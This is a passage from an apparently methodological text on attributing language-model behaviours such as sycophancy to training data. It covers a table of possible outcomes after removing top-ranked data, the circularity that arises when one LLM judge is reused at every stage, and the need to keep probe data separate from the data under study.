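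After removing the top-ranked data, an investigator could measure both the behaviour and the concept, reading the concept with a second direction that was not used in the ranking. Different combinations of results would suggest different explanations.

| Behaviour | Independent concept reading | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Lower | The data may have affected behaviour through the concept |
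| Weaker | Unchanged | The data worked by another route, or the new reading misses the concept |
| Unchanged | Lower | The model does not use what the reading detects, or the concept has moved |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The data had little effect, or the remaining data was enough |

Even the first outcome is not conclusive, because the concept and the behaviour could both have changed for some other reason.

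An LLM judge can introduce a subtler circularity. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used a judge to select the responses from which they computed persona vectors. Kowal and colleagues used one to choose the query responses for their influence functions and to score the retrained models. If a judge mistakes warmth for sycophancy at every stage, the persona vector will track warmth, the query responses will be warm, and removing warm training examples will appear to reduce sycophancy. Using a different judge or human raters for the final test would help, provided they don't make the same mistake.

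The data used to find the direction should also be separate from the data under study. Luo and colleagues trained their probe for unanswerable questions only on examples outside the fine-tuning set, so the direction could not simply reflect quirks of the examples they were analysing. Separating the data doesn't remove confounds that both sets share, however. If unanswerable questions tend to be shorter in both, the probe may still learn to detect length.
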